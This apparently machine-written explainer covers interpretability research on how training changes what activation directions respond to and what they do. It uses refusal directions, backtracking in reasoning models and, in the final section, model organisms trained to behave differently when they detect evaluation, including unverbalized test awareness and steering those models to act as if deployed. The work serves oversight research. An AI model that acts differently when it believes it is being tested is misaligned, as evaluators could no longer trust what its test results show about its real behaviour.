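# When training changes what a feature does but not what it responds to, or the reverse

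## The two sides of a feature and how each is measured

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them through dozens of layers before it outputs a probability for every possible next word. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to *directions* in the space of activations. When a request is harmful, or a statement is true, the activations tend to lie further along the corresponding direction than they otherwise would. When researchers push the activations along such a direction, the model's behaviour often changes too. For instance, a chat model may refuse a harmless request.

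A direction's *input selectivity* is which inputs make the activations point strongly along it. Its *output effect* is how the output changes when someone adds, removes or replaces it. These are separate facts about the direction, but a name such as "the refusal direction" doesn't distinguish them. Neither does the word *feature*, which refers to whatever a direction, or a single neuron, represents.

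The shorthand becomes risky when a model is trained further. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. They then turn it into a *post-trained model* with instruction, preference, safety or reasoning training, and they can save the weights at any point as a *checkpoint*. Between two checkpoints, a direction can gain or lose an effect on the output while the same inputs still activate it, or the inputs that activate it can change while its effect stays the same. Either one-sided change is a *divergence*. Detecting one requires measuring each side separately at both checkpoints.

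### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer carries a vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. This vector holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as a fixed embedding of the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map and "writes" to it by adding its result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

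The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so researchers look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates. If h is the stream at some layer and v is a unit vector, the projection v·h measures how much of the signal along v is present.

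The commonest recipe for finding v is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidate vectors, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Because that direction was chosen for its effect on the output of one checkpoint, a study that applies it to another checkpoint should expect it to have some advantage in the first.

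The main alternative to the difference in means is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight vector w so that the score w·h separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The two methods generally give different vectors. Suppose the means of two groups differ by one unit along each of two axes, and the variance within each group is nine times as large along the second axis as along the first. The difference in means is (1, 1), but the best separating direction is proportional to (1, 1/9), because a good classifier gives little weight to the noisier second axis.

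### Measuring input selectivity

One measures selectivity by computing v·h on labelled inputs and checking how well it separates the labels. The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

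A high AUC shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. This caution applies to every probe, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) repeats it for language identity. The AUC also doesn't measure the size of the signal. If training shrinks both the gap between two groups and the noise to a tenth of what they were, the AUC stays the same, though later layers now receive a much weaker input. The average gap in projection should therefore be reported with the AUC.

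### Measuring output effect

*Steering* replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where α is the strength. *Ablation* removes the component along v:

h′ = h − v(vᵀh), for v of length one

After ablation, the projection on v is zero for every input. In both cases, the output effect is the difference between the behaviour's score with the intervention and its score without it. The score could be, for example, the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase.

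Steering tests whether more of the signal is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the results can differ. If a behaviour requires two signals at once, removing either one breaks it, but supplying only one has no effect. If either signal is enough on its own, supplying one produces the behaviour, but removing one changes nothing.

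*Activation patching* overwrites a model's activations with ones saved from another run. For example, one can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen part with the saved values. If the probability moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the language and the question stay fixed. The saved activations can also come from a different checkpoint. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched hidden states for simple factual statements between base and post-trained models. Base-model states almost always worked in the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training had kept the old representations usable and developed new ones alongside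 them.

The best direction for detecting a concept is not always the best one for changing behaviour, even within a single checkpoint. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of vectors running from a noise-adjusted discriminant to the plain difference in means, and tested each vector for both detection and steering in three models. Detection peaked near the discriminant end, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, so how much the choice of vector matters depends on the concept.

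Theory also supports the preference for the difference in means. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, of all constant shifts, it brings negative examples closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. It also beat the classifier-based and principal-component methods on all seven multiple-choice behaviours they tested in a Llama chat model.

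The two sides differ more sharply in features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of candidate features, each with its own direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave each feature in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its direction points to in the vocabulary. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those same tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82, output score close to zero), but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair. Features like the first were more common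 in early layers, and features like the second in late layers.

A mismatch between the two sides of a feature at one checkpoint is normal. It counts as a divergence only if a comparison with another checkpoint shows that one side has changed.

### Why training can move one side alone

The layer where h sits divides the network into two parts. The layers below compute h from the input, and the layers above compute the output from h. Input selectivity therefore depends on the lower part, while output effect depends mostly on the upper part. The *writers* of a direction are the components that put a signal on it, and its *readers* are the later components that act on it. Writers and readers have different weights, so a training update can change one set and leave the other unchanged. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make the same distinction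 between how a representation forms and how it is used, and they call claims about the two logically distinct.

Later layers are not linear, so the same push can have different results depending on what else is in the stream. Shafran and Geva (2026) showed in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that, for a small push, the change in a concept's probability is the product of three quantities: how much the output moves at all, how much room the context leaves for the concept, and whether the push points towards the concept in that context. Across 50 concepts in four model families, the effect was 95% smaller when the context left little room for the concept, and poor alignment could reverse it. An output effect is therefore a property of a direction and a set of prompts together. It can change because the later layers that read the direction changed or because something else in the stream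 did.

### A toy model

A toy model with three parameters, a, w and b, can show the possibilities. Let x be 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. The writer puts a signal of size p = a·x on the direction. The reader multiplies p by w, and the rest of the network contributes a constant b. The network refuses if w·p + b > 0. Steering adds α to p.

The starting values are a = 2, w = 0 and b = −1. Harmful inputs give p = 2 and harmless ones give p = 0, so the direction separates them perfectly. But it has no effect on the total, which is −1 whatever p is.

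Now suppose training sets w to 1. The projections do not change, so neither does selectivity. A harmful input now gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the model refuses it. Adding 2 to a harmless input gives the same total, so the model refuses that too.

Suppose further training then sets a = 0. Harmful inputs no longer add anything along the direction, so the total is −1 and the model complies. The reader is still in place, though, so adding 2 along the direction still causes refusal. This is the reverse divergence, in which the feature keeps its output effect but loses its selectivity.

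In the last case, a is back to 2, w is still 1 and b is −3. Both writer and reader are intact, but some other part of the network now pushes harder towards compliance. A harmful input gives 2 − 3 = −1, and the model complies. Adding 2 to a harmless input also gives −1, so the model still complies. Adding 4 gives 1, and the model refuses.

| Setting | AUC | Refuses harmful input | Refuses harmless input after adding 2 | Refuses harmless input after adding 4 |
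|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, w = 0, b = −1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| a = 2, w = 1, b = −1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| a = 0, w = 1, b = −1 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| a = 2, w = 1, b = −3 | 1 | no | no | yes |

The first and last rows differ in only one column. A researcher who steered only at strength 2 would see a direction that still detects harmful inputs but no longer has any effect, and would conclude that training had disconnected the reader. That conclusion is false in the last row, where training left the reader unchanged and strengthened what opposes it.

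Trying more strengths rules out that error, but in this example, counting refusals cannot distinguish a weakened reader from a stronger competitor at any strength. On harmless inputs the model refuses once α exceeds −b/w, which is 3 in the last row. The threshold is also 3 for a reader at a third of its former weight, with w = 1/3 and b = −1. The two cases can be distinguished with a graded score, such as the difference in log-probability between a refusing and a complying first word. In the toy model, the total w·p + b rises by one unit per unit of α with the intact reader and by a third of a unit with the weakened one.

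Such thresholds appear in practice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports two sparse-autoencoder features that cross the same refusal threshold at very different strengths. The one with many close neighbours in the dictionary crosses it at a much lower strength.

### The transfer test

Given two checkpoints, a direction can be found at either one and applied at either one, which gives four experiments. *Forward transfer* uses a direction found at the earlier checkpoint to probe or steer the later one, and *backward transfer* does the reverse. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran all four experiments for steering in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using one vector from a base model and one from a reasoning model, both computed on the same texts.

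The pattern across the four cells carries the information. These are the idealised outcomes for steering when A is the earlier checkpoint:

| Change from A to B | A's direction in A | A's direction in B | B's direction in A | B's direction in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training adds a reader | no effect | effect | no effect | effect |
| Training removes the writer | effect | effect | no effect | no effect |
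| The signal moves to a new direction | effect | no effect | no effect | effect |

If training adds a reader, both vectors work in B and neither works in A. If training removes the writer, whether a vector works depends on which model it came from. Harmful and harmless inputs no longer differ along the old direction in B, so a difference in means computed there cannot recover it. B's readers would still respond if someone supplied the signal, but a researcher who looked only inside B would miss them. In the third row, each vector works only in the model it came from. A pure rotation of the stream would produce this pattern, and it is not a divergence because both sides of the feature have moved together.

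Checkpoints of one model usually stay close enough for a vector to mean roughly the same thing in each, and the cosine similarity between the vectors from two checkpoints gives a first check. Steering measures only what the feature does. Measuring what it responds to requires projecting the same labelled inputs onto each vector at each checkpoint and comparing the AUCs and the gaps.

Studies sometimes normalise such tables. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved trained steering vectors among related models and scored each result on a scale where 0 is the recipient's score with no vector and 1 is its score with its own vector. This makes different recipients comparable. However, the raw scores are more informative in the case of most interest here, when a checkpoint's own vector has almost no effect, because normalising then means dividing by a number near zero.

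### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to a network's activations will disrupt its behavior, so the first control is a random vector of equal norm. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, a random vector as long as its anger-minus-calm vector left the character of the completions unchanged, while one ten times as long shifted them noticeably. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that three random directions had no effect at moderate strengths, but one of them partly suppressed the model's refusals at a very large strength.

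Beating a random direction is a weak test, though. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions in the stream at a time, around 1% of its dimensions, and most random vectors largely miss them. Two vectors of equal length can therefore disturb the output by different amounts. For a stricter test, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Another option is to steer with a real direction for something else. Ward and colleagues, for example, included vectors for deduction sentences and problem set-up sentences among their baselines.

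The toy model is the reason to test a range of strengths. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 20 strengths in both directions, in units of 5% of the average activation norm, and ran random and orthogonal vectors through the same procedure. Relative units matter even more when comparing checkpoints, because training can change the size of the activations, and a fixed α is then a weaker push in one model than in the other. The sweep should end where the text stops being coherent, because effects beyond that point are hard to interpret, as the string of "school" shows.

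Even a full sweep can produce a false null. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model and found no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. The rate was also zero before steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase. Ablating a refusal direction in a model that already complies with everything has the same problem. A related problem affects base models. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. If a refusal is a very improbable continuation in a base model, steering may fail to produce one even if some reader exists.

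Finally, the prompts have to match across the two measurements and the two checkpoints. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies with the input and the wording, and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. In Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiments, an intermediate vector at first steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means. When they used the same kind of text for probing and steering, the advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third.

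Matching prompts between a base model and a chat model is hard because only the chat model has learned the markup that separates a user's turn from the assistant's. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how often models abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. With chat markup, post-training seemed to make this more common in four model families. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four families.

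## A direction that causes backtracking only after reasoning training

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. They sometimes abandon one approach and start another, often with the word "Wait". Researchers call this *backtracking*. Models without reasoning training do it much less. The training could create the behaviour from scratch, or it could make new use of something the base model already contains.

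*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with five models that had no reasoning training. The reasoning models wrote nearly twice as many sentences per answer (27.6 against 14.4), and a larger share of those sentences backtracked. In three of the reasoning models, adding a backtracking vector made the model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. This showed that a direction can control backtracking in a model that has already been trained to reason, but it did not show where the direction came from.

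Ward and colleagues studied that question in two models. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model from Meta. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the same model after the company DeepSeek trained it on reasoning text generated by its much larger R1 model, a procedure called distillation.

### Finding the direction in both models

Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model work through 300 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. They then ran the same texts through both models. For each model, they took the mean activation at layer 10 of 32 over positions shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the mean over all the traces. The base model was processing another model's reasoning, so its vector reflects how it represents such text, which it might never generate itself.

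A vector taken at the word "Wait" might encode little more than that word, so Ward and colleagues also tried earlier positions. The best vectors for steering came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, rather than from the backtrack itself. The useful signal is therefore present while the model is still writing the sentence it later backtracks from.

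They chose this window by steering the reasoning model with its own vectors. They also chose the layer using results from the reasoning model. Both choices favour the reasoning model, where the effect later appeared, and the base model might respond better at another layer.

### The transfer result

Ward and colleagues added each vector to each model during text generation. Both vectors reliably caused backtracking in the reasoning model, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector did so in the base model. This is the pattern the transfer test should show when training adds a component that reads the direction.

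The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, and random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Ward and colleagues concluded that the two models share a representation, and that reasoning training repurposed it as an input to backtracking.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words in the output that are "wait" or "hmm". To check this measure, they compared sentences containing "wait" with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o labeled about 63% of these sentences as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths in the comparison. When the researchers judged flagged sentences themselves, they accepted about 83%, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes labeled real backtracking as "uncertainty". The keyword is good enough to detect a large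 increase, but the size of the increase at high strengths is less certain.

Replacing the word count with a language-model judge would not necessarily help. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested two such judges on sentences from the start and end of a reasoning-training run. The share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to human labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one judge's labels.

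Ward and colleagues also compared their vector with several baselines in the reasoning model, including the vectors for deduction and problem set-up, the average activation, an amplified copy of the current activation, and random Gaussian noise. The backtracking vector clearly had a larger effect than any of them. But noise alone also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text seemed to stay coherent. Perhaps any disturbance to its internal state makes a reasoning model reconsider. If so, part of the vector's effect would be unrelated to what it represents, and only the amount by which it exceeds the effect of noise would be evidence about this direction.

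The layers above layer 10 must do some work to turn the base model's layer-10 vector into "Wait", because the vector does not significantly promote that token directly. The logit lens shows this. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to give every token a score, and multiplying a steering vector by the same matrix shows which tokens it directly promotes. The layer-10 vector had no significant positive score for tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did score positively, but they were worse at steering. The repurposing claim depends on the later layers' role, since a direct token boost would need no new mechanism for using the vector.

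### Whether the same inputs activate it

Calling this a divergence also requires that the direction responds to roughly the same inputs in both models, and the evidence for that is indirect. When Ward and colleagues projected the reasoning model's activations onto the base model's vector, the direction was active across much of the text. Some backtracks occurred when it was inactive, and it was often active where no backtrack followed. The direction therefore fails as a probe for backtracking, and without a known trigger there is nothing specific to compare between the two models.

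The cosine between the two vectors cannot show that the direction is connected with backtracking. Both vectors came from the same texts and positions, and one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. If the positions before a backtrack differed from the rest in some irrelevant way, such as coming later in the text, both vectors would include that difference. We should therefore expect a fairly high cosine even if the direction is unrelated to backtracking.

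The steering result is better evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a vector made of irrelevant differences would cause backtracking. It supports the claim that, before a backtrack, the base model's activations already shift, on average, in a direction that can trigger backtracking in the reasoning-trained model. The stronger claim, that the direction has the same selectivity in both models, would require comparing projections at the same labelled positions in each.

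Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, came closer to such a comparison with Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 base model and its R1-distilled version. They compared hidden states from the token just before "wait" with hidden states from the same kinds of token, such as full stops, in places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The two groups separated clearly in both models when plotted in two dimensions. Because both groups used the same kinds of token, the token itself can't explain the separation. However, a plot doesn't measure how well a single direction separates the groups, and a state so close to "wait" may already encode the coming word.

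The weak probing result may also mean that backtracking has several inputs. Ward and colleagues suspected this because their vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found support for this in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they asked how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 9. They computed one direction as the difference in means between high and low confidence, and another from the contrast between the final proposal, after which the model stops, and earlier ones.

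Switching from subtracting the confidence direction to adding it lowered the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or similar by 59 to 74 percentage points. The same switch with the direction computed directly from stopping lowered it by 56 to 81 points. The two directions were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.028 in the layers where the confidence direction worked best. At least two separate signals can therefore control the same behaviour.

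One of the three models was an R1-distilled model, like Ward and colleagues' but larger. The confidence direction had its strongest steering effect in this model, but its projection did not correlate with whether the model stopped. The projection did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Here too, good steering did not come with good detection, so Ward and colleagues' probing failure does not discredit their steering result, though it does make "the backtracking direction" a misleading name.

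### Whether the base model could backtrack at all

The more serious problem is that the null result in the base model is a floor effect. Llama-3.1-8B never backtracked in these experiments, with or without steering. If a model lacks a behaviour entirely, no vector can switch it on, so we learn little about a particular vector from its failure to do so.

Word choice could produce the same null result. A base model might reconsider its work with "however" or "let's try again", and a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss it. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" usually comes from training text. In 13 of 14 cases where the base model did not use the word, fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems it attempts itself, introduced the word in only 1 of 18 cases, although it raised accuracy on a mathematics test by a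 median of 42.9 points. Ward and colleagues' reasoning model writes "wait" 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. Distillation could have taught it both the word and the behaviour, or only the word, for a behaviour that already existed in some form.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that some base models have a weak form of the behaviour. Their Qwen model reflected on its work in 0.6% of its answers to mathematics problems. When they gave it the opening of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before a reflection, the rate rose to 18.6%. The distilled model's rate was close to 100%. They also report that a self-reflection vector could increase or decrease reflection in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, unlike in the Llama experiment. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues took their vector from a position right next to "wait" and used a different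 model family. Still, the null result in Llama may depend on the prompts, the position or the model.

Even with the floor effect, the same steering makes the reasoning model write "Wait" and doesn't make the base model do so. But the floor effect makes it uncertain where training made the change. Ward and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the reasoning model gained components that read this direction and start a backtrack. Suppose instead that the direction represents doubt, and that steering increases doubt in both models. If training only taught the model to write "Wait" when in doubt, the components that read the direction would be the same as before, and the change would be downstream of them. Ward and colleagues themselves conjecture that the vector represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. Counting two words isn't enough to tell what that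 concept does in the base model.

A better test would start from text in which backtracking is plausible, as Zhu and colleagues did, and measure how steering changes the log-probability of a range of phrases that signal reconsideration. Another option is to test a base model that already writes "wait", where a null result would be much more informative. Kou and colleagues found several such models. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter base model from the open OLMo-3 family, uses the word about 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens.

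### What distillation added

Later work on the same Llama pair suggests that the base model does lack much of what the reasoning model has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models by steering their base models. In the hybrid model, the base model writes the text. Whenever its most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviours. The hybrid then adds a vector trained to produce that behaviour in the base model.

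These hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% for four distilled models. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.6% alone and 44.0% with steering, while its distilled version scored 94.3%. The difference between training methods also appeared when both reasoning models came from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The hybrids recovered 49% to 94% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 13% to 32% for the distilled one, depending on the benchmark.

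Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They note that poorly optimised vectors could also explain the low recovery. Although accuracy doesn't measure backtracking, the result makes a missing behaviour a more likely reason for the Llama null. It also counts against Ward and colleagues' claim that reasoning models repurpose existing representations "rather than learn new capabilities from scratch". The two findings are compatible if distillation created new mechanisms and connected an existing representation to them.

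In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Troitskii, Pal and colleagues found a similar mixture in this pair. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that gives each feature a direction in both models. From 32,768 features at layer 15, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. The two models shared many features in both groups. Others belonged mainly to the reasoning model, especially among those that lowered the probability. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this sorting into shared and model-specific features is imperfect, and they steered only the reasoning model, so their results cannot show which shared features gained an effect during training.

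### Reasoning vectors in other model families

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* provides evidence from more models, but for vectors trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with the model's own weights frozen. The table gives the normalised transfer scores for mathematics accuracy, where a score of 1 means that the transferred vectors work as well as the receiving model's own. The instruct models are versions trained to follow instructions.

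| Model family | Base model's vectors in the instruct model | Instruct model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

In all three families, forward transfer worked better than backward transfer, as Du and colleagues also found with patched hidden states. However, vectors from a mathematics-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.74 in the base model but made the instruct model worse, at −0.34.

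These vectors are weaker evidence of shared representations than their scores might suggest, because reinforcement learning chose them for their effect on accuracy and the experiment did not measure which inputs activate the same directions. Some of the effect can also be shallow. In the mathematics-tuned Qwen model, a vector trained at the last layer alone mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer, and adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows that steering directions often remain useful after further training, but not that training gave an existing signal a new effect.

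That finding rests on one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues describe it as an existence proof. The reasoning model in that pair was also trained by distillation, and both Kou and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues found that distillation and reinforcement learning add different things to a model. If reinforcement learning mostly draws on existing mechanisms, the base model of a reasoning model trained that way might already backtrack when steered, and the one-sided change could be smaller or absent. Cheng and colleagues propose following their confidence direction through reasoning training to see whether its link to stopping grows stronger. Measuring both its projections and its steering effect at each checkpoint would show whether one changes before the other.

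## A test-detection direction that comes to control a trained habit

In the backtracking case, researchers had to work out afterwards how reasoning training had changed the model, but in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) chose the change. They computed a direction that distinguishes being tested from ordinary use, then trained the model to behave differently when tested, and checked whether the direction from before training controlled the new behaviour.

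Hua and colleagues wanted to know whether steering could make a model act as if nobody were testing it, because a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*, and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Ordinary models do represent the difference between testing and deployment. For example, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to separate real test prompts from real deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

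### Training the habit

Hua and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Llama Nemotron 49B, to write Python type hints when tested and to leave them out otherwise. Type hints label each function argument and return value with its type, such as "int" for a whole number. They are optional, and programs normally run the same without them. Writing them is harmless and easy to count. Researchers call a model built to have a chosen property a *model organism*.

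The first stage was continued pretraining, which means more next-word prediction, on two sets of invented documents about the model. One set describes the model as writing type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. The other describes it as knowing that any connection to Wood Labs, a fictional evaluation company, always means a test. To respond to a Wood Labs cue with type hints, the model has to combine these two facts. *Model Organisms of Eval Awareness* (Africa, 2026) calls this a two-hop test and recommends keeping the two facts in separate documents, so that the model can't simply associate the cue's words with type hints.

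The second stage was expert iteration, in which the model answers many prompts and the researchers fine-tune it on the answers that show the desired behaviour (here, type hints in test settings). Africa warns that rewarding a behaviour directly may produce the behaviour without the inference behind it. For example, a model could learn to write type hints whenever it sees "Wood Labs" without representing a test.

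*Anton de la Fuente's Shortform* reports that, after training, the model annotated 82% of arguments and return values with the cue in the system prompt and 26% without it, averaged over 128 coding prompts and five wordings of the cue. Conversational claims such as "You're deployed now" did not stop the model from annotating, because Hua and colleagues had trained it to ignore them. But when de la Fuente kept the cue and added "INFO: Not evaluation" to the user's message, the rate fell to 29%. Hua repeated this experiment and got somewhat different numbers but the same pattern. De la Fuente attributes the drop to a gap in the training data. The drop is also evidence against Africa's worry, since the extra line would not have weakened a fixed link between "Wood Labs" and type hints.

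### What the old vector does after training

Hua and colleagues computed their vector from the original model, before either stage of training, using 16 pairs of short prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". Using the vector to steer the trained model towards deployment suppressed the test behaviour, even when the cue was present.

The vector was computed from the original model, before it learned the habit, and none of the pairs mentions code, so the vector can't have been fitted to the habit. A vector computed after training could be, because a test prompt would by then also prepare the model to write type hints. The difference between test and deployment activations would mix recognising the test with preparing to act on it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates these two parts in a trained model of the same general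 kind, using "context probes" for recognition and "behavior probes" for the choice of action. Steering with a context probe increased the test behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested.

Training on the documents alone was enough to connect the vector to type hints. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua steered the model after the first stage, when the habit was weaker, at strengths of −0.4 and 0.4. Type-hint use fell at −0.4 and rose at 0.4, both when the model reasoned before answering and when they told it not to. They discarded 17% of the answers in the no-reasoning condition because the model had reasoned anyway. A vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise the rate with one sign and lower it with the other.

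A commenter on that post describes repeating the experiment on the fully trained model, with each answer forced to begin with code. The model then no longer distinguished test from deployment settings, but steering still changed how many type hints it wrote. This resembles the row of the toy model in which the reader works but the writer supplies no signal. Perhaps the model has to reason in writing before it recognises a test.

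That can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the reasoning of a Nemotron model with the same kind of habit until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap in type-hint use between test and deployment settings still remained, at 7.0 percentage points for this model and 65.3 points for a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Some recognition therefore survives without being written down, though how much depends heavily on the model.

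Whether training gave the vector a *new* effect depends on how the vector affected type hints in the original model. The abstract of Hua and colleagues' paper reports its effect only after training, and mentions no comparison with a random vector of the same length. An effect before training is quite possible, because a model might write more formal code, including type hints, when it detects a test. If steering already changed the frequency of type hints in the original model, training strengthened an existing effect. Steering the original model would settle this. The result would be easier to interpret than the null result for backtracking, because models write some type hints anyway, so the baseline rate is probably not too low for an effect to show.

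### A habit the original model did not have

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a second case that largely avoids this problem. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, using about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that does this. Further training on edited examples taught the model not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning.

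The original model printed the section sign in fewer than 1% of its answers on each of 16 datasets. The sign also has no natural connection with being tested, whereas careful code might. Donnelly and colleagues report steering only for the trained model, but it is hard to see why an "evaluation" vector would have promoted the sign before training.

They computed several vectors from the original model, and the one from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs steered best. They added it at six of the model's 64 layers, scaled to 10% of the typical activation's length when steering towards evaluation and 12% when steering towards deployment. They also used the direction as a probe on the activations just before the model starts reasoning, to predict whether it would print the sign. The table shows the four datasets on which they both steered and probed.

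| Prompts | Sign printed, no steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment | AUC as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests, most with added test cues) | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks that hint at a test) | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.44 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.93 |

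Steering has a large effect in both directions, except on BBH, where steering towards evaluation added nothing. The effect also grows smoothly with steering strength. On a separate set of questions, the model printed the sign 98.1% of the time without steering, 82.8% with a vector 8% as long as the typical activation, and 46.6% with one 12% as long, while its accuracy hardly changed. Donnelly and colleagues compared five directions for steering, but all five concern evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show how much effect an unrelated vector would have. They also chose the layers and strengths by their effect on the trained model, which makes a large effect on that model more likely.

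Telling the model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated raised the sign rate more than steering with the vector did. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0% without steering, 40.8% with steering, and 94.3% with the system prompt statement. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% on every dataset.

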